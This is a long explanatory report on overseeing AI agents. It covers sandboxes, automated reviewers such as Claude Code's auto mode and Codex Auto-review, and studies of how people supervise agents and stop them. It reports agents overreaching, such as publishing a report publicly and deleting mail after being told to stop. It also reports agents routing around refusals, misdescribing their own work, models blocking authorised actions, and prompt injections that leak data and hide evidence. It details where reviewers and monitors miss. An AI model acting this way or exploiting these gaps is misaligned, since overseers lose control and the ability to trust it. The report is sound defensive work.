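- Name the exact action, file and recipient, using the software's record instead of the agent's description.
- State the combined consequence in a sentence, such as "This would send individual invoice rows to the auditor."
- Link that sentence to the recorded steps behind it, with a small diagram if the data passed through several files.
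- Show the running total whenever a limit covers a day, a month or a whole job.
- List any assumptions the agent made and anything it looked for but could not find.
- Mark evidence that is missing or out of date, and label any text that the model wrote.
- State whether the approver can undo the action, and by when.
- Offer an alternative to yes and no where one exists, such as "Send the totals file instead", and explain what each choice will do.
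- Leave out check marks that rest only on the agent's word.

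## Replacing prompts with sandboxes and automated reviewers

Even a clear approval prompt takes a person's time and attention, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can exhaust both. Developers can reduce the number of prompts in two main ways, by running the agent in a sandbox or by having an automated reviewer check its actions in place of a person.

### What a sandbox prevents

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces these limits, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user sets the limits once, and the agent can then run commands within them without asking about each one.

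A sandbox needs both file isolation, which stops the agent from reading or changing anything outside certain folders, and network isolation, which stops it from contacting unapproved addresses. Suppose a prompt injection in a web page tells a coding agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger. File isolation keeps the agent from reading the password file, but without network isolation the agent could still send out the project it is working on. With only network isolation, it could still delete the user's photos.

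Like a read-only credential, a sandbox still restricts an agent that misbehaves, because the operating system blocks forbidden actions regardless of why the model attempted them. In a post on containment, Anthropic distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do, and notes that any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail.

Sandboxes still fail, often through access that people deliberately allowed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures at trust boundaries and along permitted network routes. A sandbox around the finance assistant would have to allow emails to the auditor, so it would not stop the assistant from attaching the wrong file.

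A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. In one project, the usual command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, the project's settings make the same command delete the source code and its history. A sandbox would permit both because the agent must be able to delete files in the project folder.

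### Fewer prompts, more configuration

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and only the other 720 would have needed a person's approval.

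Both companies measured their own products on their own engineers' work, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox setup. The figures count interruptions, so they do not show how many of the avoided prompts would have concerned something dangerous.

The main drawback of sandboxes is maintenance. Anthropic says each new capability needs configuring, and anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Codex's default sandbox has no network access, so an agent that needs to download a software library has to stop and ask for permission. Someone can approve that address, but the next task may need a different one. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users turn to a mode with no sandbox, or write rules so broad that they permit almost anything.

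### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews an action

An automated reviewer can handle the requests that a sandbox leaves over, or review actions where there is no sandbox. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), is now the built-in starting mode on every plan. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, auto mode works like this:

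1. Some actions run without review. They include reading and searching files, anything covered by the user's own narrow "allow" rules, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later through version control.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a fast filter. A model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Actions that it does not flag go ahead.
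3. The model considers each flagged action again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides. This is slower and costs more, but most actions never get this far.
4. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives a refusal with a reason, and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
5. After 3 consecutive blocks, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If it is running with no user present, it ends the process.

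The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as irreversibly destroying data, weakening security settings or sending internal data outside. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not authorise the agent to make changes.

In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and Anthropic says the agent then asked the user what to do. A bare refusal might have led it to try another public site.

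The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the reviewer, and removes the contents of files and web pages so that instructions hidden there do not reach it. A separate scanner checks that material and warns the agent if it looks like a prompt injection. This filtering also removes some useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

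When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's text and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. By August, Anthropic was also giving the reviewer a few facts from the surrounding software, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

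### The March 2026 error rates

An automated reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real cases of overreach and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
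|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from agents that were really trying to solve a user's problem.

The reviewer's 17% miss rate is an imprecise estimate because it comes from only 52 cases. It corresponds to about 9 missed dangerous actions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

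That range accounts only for chance variation. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and if people missed it because it was subtle, a model might miss it too.

### Why most blocks are wrong

Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, most of the reviewer's blocks may stop harmless actions, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the reviewer catches about 8 of the 10. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40, so only about 8 of its 48 blocks (one in six) stop dangerous actions.

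In general, if p is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, then

share of blocks that are right = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows well:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
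| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The uncertainty about the miss rate has little effect on the last column. With 10 dangerous actions, 15% to 19% of blocks are right for any miss rate from 9% to 30%. But the uncertainty makes a large difference to the harm, since about one to three dangerous actions get through over that range.

A wrong block is tolerable in auto mode because the agent usually only has to try again. If every block prompted the user for approval instead, five out of six prompts would be false alarms, and users would probably learn to click through them. The fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions, and only about one in 92 of its blocks would be correct.

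Waiting for 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total before calling a person makes it more likely that the person is needed. If false blocks occurred at random, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to accumulate 20. In practice they probably cluster, because a reviewer that misinterprets a job may block it repeatedly, but a person can correct that too. The limit on consecutive blocks also restricts how often an agent can retry something dangerous. If each try had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three tries would succeed at least once 43% of the time.

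### Auto mode and manual approval in real use

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June. It included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

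This comparison is useful because it concerns real work, and the gap persisted at every severity level that Anthropic tested. It also agrees with Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, in which the reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

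Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so careful users may do their most dangerous work with manual approval. That would raise the figure for manual approval even if people reviewed well. Other differences could favour manual approval, such as auto mode sessions running longer and leaving more time for something to go wrong. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show that switching from manual approval to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

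Anthropic has also strengthened the reviewer since March, after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing it with artificial attacks. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on ordinary work.

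### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, which reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent keeps the same file and network limits, but a second agent answers these requests instead of a person. Auto mode also reviews shell commands that affect only the project, so it has more chances to catch harm there, while Codex relies more on limits that do not involve a model's judgement.

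In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

They report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. For prompt injection, it refused 99.3% of cases in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when they included other categories, such as destructive deletions. They say that most of the misses were not serious, and that OpenAI's researchers often judged them so too. They also say that testers misled the reviewer and that it does not guarantee security. The reviewer never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox, and a model deliberately hiding its aims could make a harmful request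 look ordinary.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran the only direct comparison of the two products. It made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each combination of model and settings. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with Codex's Full Access mode, which has neither sandbox nor reviewer.

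Anthropic presents this as a result for auto mode, but even without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attacks on its latest models succeeded on average, so the reviewer had almost no attacks left to stop. The test is better evidence for OpenAI's safeguards, since the success rate was about 70% lower with them. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

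### What independent tests found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for work on software infrastructure. Each makes the user's general aim clear but leaves open which things the agent should change, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something while working on these requests, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each action with the correct one.

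*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested models rather than finished products. It presented 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting with 106 descriptions of a workplace agent about to act, many of them modelled on public incidents. The agent should proceed in 56 of these cases and hold for review in the other 50.

| Test | Cases | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
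| Anthropic, auto mode | Employees' real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review | Artificial overreach, and employees' real requests | 9.7% | At most 0.9% of requests reviewed |
| Ji and colleagues, auto mode | Actions after ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 31.9% of actions reviewed |
| Serdar and Mertayak, 30 model settings | Written descriptions of decisions | 1.0% | 28.1% |

The 81.0% miss rate (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) partly reflects auto mode's design. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. But the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 it examined. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their requests were deliberately ambiguous. Still, people often give agents vague instructions, so a company whose staff write requests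 like "clean up the old files" should expect a miss rate well above 17%.

The models in SteerBench-Work almost always held actions when they should have, but they also held many that the evidence justified. In one case, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients although a legal review has found the method unlawful. All 30 settings correctly held the action. In the matching case, the agent is about to send one notice, and official checks have confirmed the legal authority, the person's records and the fairness of the procedure, but 24 of the 30 settings still held it. Overall, the models were right 98.5% of the time on the 24 cases based on harmful public incidents, and 63.8% of the time on the 13 cases that reverse the evidence in this way.

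The 28.1% figure depends on debatable judgements about when an agent should proceed. The majority answers of three independent raters matched 87.7% of the benchmark's labels, and using those answers instead would raise the false-block rate to 41.1%. Leaving out 17 cases in which the test software had added a questionable risk flag would lower it to 19.4%. The "proceed" cases may also be harder than the "hold" cases. Real work contains far more easy decisions, so neither the 28.1% nor the 31.9% from AmPermBench belongs in the base-rate calculation for ordinary use.

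Both benchmarks suggest that models have trouble judging whether someone has authorised a risky action. In AmPermBench, the reviewer often allows actions when part of the authorisation is missing, whereas models in SteerBench-Work often refuse actions that have been authorised. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own reviewer, whose misses came mostly from misjudging consent. A company can help by stating exactly what the agent may do, which also makes a person's review easier.

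A more capable model may not solve this. Trębacz and colleagues write that in OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and understanding what the user wanted. In SteerBench-Work, however, the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest average accuracy, at 92.8%. When Serdar and Mertayak set it to reason for longer, its false-block rate rose from 14.3% to 30.4%. Companies should test a reviewer on their own kind of work before they pay for a larger model.

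### Letting the reviewer see the effects

Wu and colleagues argue that reviewers miss harm because they assess a command without information about what it will do. They tested this by running auto mode with non-Anthropic models as both agent and reviewer, so their results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells.

On 682 programming tasks that could easily lead to harm, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval at all. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. The runs without approval used different surrounding software, which may explain part of both differences. On another 102 tasks, an ordinary-looking command started a tool that destroyed a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these with auto mode and 71.6% without approval.

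Their own system, Caper, combines a sandbox with a reviewer. Caper saves the state of the sandbox, runs the command there and records which files changed and which network connections the command attempted. The reviewer then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the reviewer allows the command, the changes stay. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent a reason.

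When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper, using the same two models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. Giving the reviewer a report of the effects also reduced false blocks. In Caper's standard version, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of harmless copies of the second set of tasks without the report and 1.0% with it. With the report, it took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as without it.

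The researchers built the second set of tasks themselves, around the problem that Caper solves. Neither set includes an attacker who adapts to Caper. Caper covers only shell commands, and it cuts off the network while it tests a command because restoring a sandbox cannot retrieve an email or a payment. It suits work on local files much better than most of the finance assistant's tasks.

### The dispute over removing the human approver

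Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks companies should stop relying on people to approve large numbers of agent actions. "Humans are not terribly consistent," he told The Register in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026). The French technology site Clubic reports that he compares approvers to medical staff surrounded by alarms, who respond to every one on the first day but stop after enough false ones.

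Brandwine's other concern is how agents respond to a refusal. An agent that has to upgrade a database may decide to delete it as a step towards that goal. If the agent learns only that deletion is forbidden, it tries to reach the same result by other means. Brandwine says that agents do much better when they also learn the reason, such as the impact on production systems, and he recommends including the reason in the original instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI also give reasons with their refusals.

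Amazon replaces repeated approval with absolute prohibitions, for example on deleting whole servers, and with policies it generates for each task to limit what an agent may do. Since March 2026, its agent platform has been able to check tool calls against rules kept outside the agent's code, where security staff can audit them. Amazon therefore sells what Brandwine recommends, and he gives no error rates for it in these interviews. The research on approval fatigue supports his view of human approvers but doesn't show that automatically generated policies are correct.

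His argument also does not fully support products like auto mode, because a model, unlike a fixed prohibition, may not give the same answer every time. In SteerBench-Work, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning off was right by majority vote in 93.4% of cases, but right on all five attempts in only 79.2%.

Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and a model whose decisions they can neither inspect nor control. They want products to state when and how a model makes permission decisions. Their criticism applies most clearly to the email draft that the Claude chatbot created without asking. It is weaker for the coding tools, because users can switch auto mode off, read its default rules and add their own, and OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review. But users cannot tell from a model's instructions how it will decide a particular case.

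Another concern is that the reviewer is a model much like the agent it judges. If an agent misreads "clean up my branches", a reviewer with similar training may misread it the same way. Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which prevents the agent from persuading it but doesn't prevent shared mistakes. Anthropic's 17% miss rate already includes some of these mistakes, because one Claude model was judging the actions of others, but it excludes any that staff also overlooked. A reviewer from another company might share fewer of the agent's blind spots, but none of these tests measured that.

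These safeguards can be combined. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it still advised people to run it in isolated environments (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). For the finance assistant, the permission table already covers most actions, and a reviewer could add little beyond a second check of the auditor's email. A coding agent's commands are too varied for such a table, so it would do better in a sandbox that contains no production passwords, with an automated reviewer for requests to go outside the sandbox and an engineer to approve any change to the live database.

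## Supervising a running agent and stopping it

Sandboxes and automated reviewers let some bad actions through and don't check whether the agent is doing its job well, so somebody still has to follow the work and intervene when it goes wrong. An overseer's most useful work may come before the agent starts or after it finishes.

### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. They found four forms of oversight, each of which catches different problems:

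| Form | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Actions that somebody foresaw, such as deleting a protected folder | Problems that nobody foresaw | Writing and updating the limits |
| Joint planning | Misunderstood goals and missing requirements | Departures from the plan | Time spent explaining before work begins |
| Live monitoring | Loops, stalls and visible detours | Fast or plausible-looking errors | Continuous attention |
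| Review afterwards | Faults in the finished work | Harm that is already done | Reading unfamiliar work, often more than once |

The limits the developers set in advance included lists of forbidden actions, which software can enforce, and written instructions, which it cannot. One developer called his file of standing instructions his most important asset. Others kept the default settings, and one used an agent that another team had configured. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did.

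Joint planning means agreeing on an approach with the agent before it starts. One developer stopped letting agents work entirely alone after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a conflicting decision in another. Developers now draft plans with the agent, divide jobs into small pieces they can test separately, and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves. They find it hard to know how much to explain. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent might write a program that always stops at T, even though the developer wanted a setting for the length of the break.

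Most of the developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable. One developer found that a corrected agent did not get back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that these developers seldom watched their agents because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly. Planning had partly replaced monitoring, which may not work for agents that run for an hour. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. But the finding fits Bainbridge's argument that people are bad at watching a machine that usually works.

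### What practitioners see, and when they look

The survey by Salerno and colleagues covers a broader group. Its respondents could choose several answers about how they oversee agents:

| Practice | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
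| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The first figure can be consistent with the finding that live monitoring is rare, because someone who interrupts an agent once a week could truthfully choose that answer. The survey shows that people intervene but does not show how much of the work they watch.

Practitioners mostly understand an agent from its outputs, such as changed files, logs and written reasoning. They are less sure how it chooses its actions, when it asks for permission and where their data goes. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Almost half of the 18 people interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent. One said he could not tell what sub-agents (helpers started by a main agent) were doing or what instructions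 they had.

More information may not solve this, because 42.1% said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's reasoning when they are short of time, tired or faced with too much text. Many still want a lasting record of the agent's activity (57.9%) and a clearer view of what it has accessed (45.8%). A record helps with later review, but someone watching the agent live needs the software to pick out the few actions that matter.

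People adjust their attention to the situation. Of the respondents, 70.1% pay more attention when work is important or risky, and 31.8% pay less once an agent has proved reliable. Deadlines also affect how closely people check the work. One interviewee said that if he had three hours to deliver something, he would test whether the code worked and ship it without reading any of it.

People can reasonably supervise an agent less closely after a run of good results, but only up to a point. Fifty tasks without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence, and only if future tasks resemble past ones. If none of 50 invoices contained a prompt injection, handling them correctly doesn't show how the agent will respond to one that does.

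### Refusing an action or refusing an approach

An overseer can refuse a bad step, but the agent may then look for another way to get the same result. The practitioner who refused several requests from Codex found that it can be hard to tell whether the new approach respects the original objection.

Salerno and colleagues distinguish "do not read my password file" from "do not attempt anything that needs my password". The first rules out one action, so an agent might reasonably find the information elsewhere, while the second rules out a whole approach. Current prompts usually let the overseer refuse only the action on the screen, so the overseer has to explain any broader restriction in words and hope that the agent complies.

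Software can enforce the broader refusal if it controls a permission that every route requires. Suppose a clerk stops the finance assistant from emailing raw invoice rows to the auditor. The assistant might then put them in a shared folder that the auditor can open. Blocking the email tool would not prevent this, but withdrawing the assistant's permission to share invoice data would.

Agents can also go beyond their task without exceeding their permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Telling the agent to leave the other projects alone might have helped, but giving it access to only the one project would have prevented the extra changes.

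### Do experienced users supervise better or less?

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy shows how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

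Anthropic's interpretation is that users change strategy as they learn where their attention is useful. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

The figures are also compatible with growing complacency. Someone who has switched off approval prompts can no longer object by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. The rise in interruptions could come entirely from the switch to automatic approval. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupted 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval. Assuming equal numbers of turns per session, moving from 20% to 40% automatic approval would then raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. A gap that large between the modes may be unlikely, but Anthropic does not publish the rates for each mode. People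 who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up earlier, so the trend may not show how any individual changes.

People's reasons for interrupting do not settle the question either. According to Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, people most often wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or found the agent slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or changed the requirements (5%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but most of these reasons concern getting the work done. Users who become good at noticing when an agent wastes their time could still miss that it is copying their passwords.

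Human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is a good explanation for the drop but does not make the complex work safer.

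To separate the two readings, Anthropic could follow the same users over time and report their interruptions separately for each approval mode. It would be more useful to measure the share of harmful actions that users stop before they take effect. If users are becoming more skilful supervisors, that share should hold steady or rise with experience, and interruptions should concentrate on risky turns. The share should fall if users are becoming complacent, even as they interrupt more. The interruption rate alone is not enough to tell which is happening, because it leaves out the times when a user should have stepped in and didn't.

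### What overseers miss on the screen

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how people supervise an agent that operates websites by clicking and typing. The researchers built 16 sites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data or a question worded to confuse. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight by watching a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They could pause the recording, skip the task if they disagreed, or let the recording continue, which counted as approval. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation.

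Participants supervising an agent avoided the manipulation more often than those working alone on 10 of the 16 sites and less often on 2. On the other 4, everyone avoided it in both conditions. The simple average of the published avoidance rates is 72% for people working alone and 85% for people supervising.

That looks like a success for human oversight, but much of the credit may belong to Operator. When the researchers had earlier tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. Supervisors did almost perfectly on the first 11, averaging 98%. On the five where Operator had asked for help, they averaged only 54%, though this was still better than the 33% that people managed alone:

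| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusing question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each figure comes from only about a dozen people, so the individual rates are rough. Still, handing an agent's hardest decisions to a person helps little if the person does not understand them either.

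Supervisors also noticed less manipulation, reporting none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Many avoided a trap without recognising it, because they abandoned the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. People looked at the product the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Tang and colleagues call this narrowing of attention "attentional tunneling".

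The display made matters worse by showing the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight people described switching back and forth and often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and overseers aren't checking the small print while they work out whether the agent picked the cheapest bin bags. Being able to question or redirect the agent might have helped participants, but they couldn't because it was a recording.

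### When the agent deceives its overseer

Problems are harder to notice when an attacker has compromised the agent and its output still looks normal. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online for what seemed to be ordinary office and everyday tasks. Each person worked with agents on three of nine scenarios. In one, a note hidden in a CV made a hiring assistant favour that candidate. In another, a malicious email made a mail assistant send out private information and delete the evidence.

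Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. A "yes" or an "unsure" counted as noticing:

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder with every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Li and colleagues report that only 2.7% of users correctly identified an attack, and that three quarters of the attacks went unnoticed even when an alert halted the work. The comparison between warnings is less certain, because the paper describes three groups of roughly equal size but lists 183, 60 and 60 people in its results. Every task also included an attack, so the study could not measure how often users would raise false alarms.

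Interrupting people helped most when they could easily check the output. For a cover letter, the share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% with the initial notice to 40% with the interrupting alert. For web searches, it rose from 9.8% to 50%. The increase was smaller for email (9.3% to 15%) and travel bookings (7.9% to 15%). Someone booking a trip would have to look up the competing prices themselves to discover that the agent had inflated one.

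Before the study, 75.3% of participants were confident they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed attacks about as often as the rest. People with technical expertise noticed slightly fewer (6.8% against 9.6% with the initial notice), though a difference that small could easily be chance. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took them as a sign that the system was protecting them.

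An overseer therefore needs some evidence that does not come from the agent. The clerk overseeing the finance assistant could compare the drafted payments with the payment system's list and telephone a supplier about an odd invoice, using a number already on file. If the clerk only asked the assistant whether everything was in order, a compromised assistant would probably say that it was.

### What a working stop control needs

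Noticing a problem helps only if the overseer can stop the agent in time. In the case Yan describes, an agent deleting a safety researcher's mail continued after she told it to stop. Her order, like her earlier instruction, was only text for the model to process. If the model responds to "stop" with another deletion request, the mail is still deleted unless the surrounding software blocks the request.

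A stop button should therefore act on the software. Suppose the clerk sees the finance assistant drafting payments from forged invoices. Stopping it safely takes several steps:

1. **Block new actions.** Something outside the model has to refuse every further tool call. A proxy such as Yan's could do this by switching every rule to "never". It can only block calls that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the tools would need a block there too.
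2. **End work already under way.** A script that the assistant started a minute ago may keep running after the assistant stops. So may its sub-agents and any jobs it has scheduled for later.
3. **Withdraw its credentials.** The payment system and the archive should reject the assistant's tokens at once. This protects the company if the first two steps miss something or if an attacker has copied a token.
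4. **Check half-finished actions.** The assistant may have sent a payment draft without receiving confirmation. The clerk should find out from the payment system whether the draft exists, because the assistant's record may be wrong. Giving each draft a unique number prevents a restart from creating it twice.
5. **Leave everything in a safe state.** Here, that means holding all unreleased drafts and cancelling any email still waiting to go. The assistant should stay off until a person restarts it, since a program that restarts automatically after a failure could undo the whole procedure.

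Where an agent can safely stop depends on its task. Stopping a file search halfway does no harm, but stopping a database conversion halfway could leave records in two incompatible formats. In that case the software should either restore a saved copy or continue to the next point where the database is consistent. Somebody has to choose between these options before the work begins, because an alarmed overseer will struggle to choose well.

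Delay determines how much damage a stop can prevent:

actions completed before the agent stops = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds for the stop to take effect).

If an agent deletes two messages a second and its user notices after 30 seconds, it has already deleted 60. If stopping it takes another 5 seconds, it deletes 10 more. But if the user only closes the window, and a background process keeps a valid token for ten minutes, that process could delete another 1,200. A limit of ten deletions a minute would hold the loss to about six messages in the first 35 seconds and ten more for each minute after that.

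A stop button cannot prevent or reverse every action an agent takes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that a person consulted only after such an action has been notified but has no control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise holds that intervening during or after an agent's work has structural limits, and points to guardrails that people set before deployment.

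A delay can give people time to stop some of these actions. If the mail system holds every message from the finance assistant for ten minutes, the clerk has that long to intervene before it is sent. Delays also suit payments that can wait for an evening bank run. They do not suit an agent that must act immediately to be useful, such as one that trades shares, so that agent needs tighter limits from the start.

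### When review becomes the bottleneck

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards means nobody has to watch it constantly. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues discussed this form of oversight most. But it takes longer than reviewing one's own work. One developer compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent a long time on a small change to a font size because he had not written the code.

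Each correction adds more reading. When a developer asks an agent to fix one fault, it may change other parts of the code, so several developers felt they had to check everything again. If one version in three needs a fix, each finished change requires an average of 1.5 reviews:

reviews per finished change = 1 ÷ (1 − share of versions sent back).

Suppose a developer can carefully carry out six reviews a day, which is enough to finish four changes. If agents produce ten new changes a day, the backlog grows by six a day, or 30 in a working week, and faster agents would only make it grow faster.

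Developers cope by taking shortcuts. Many of those interviewed treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, so a sensible plan made them more confident in the code. This is risky because the same interviews showed that an agent's description of its work can differ from what it does. Others treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests are better evidence than a plan because they run the code, but they check only what somebody thought to test. If the agent also wrote the tests, the code and the tests may reflect the same misunderstanding.

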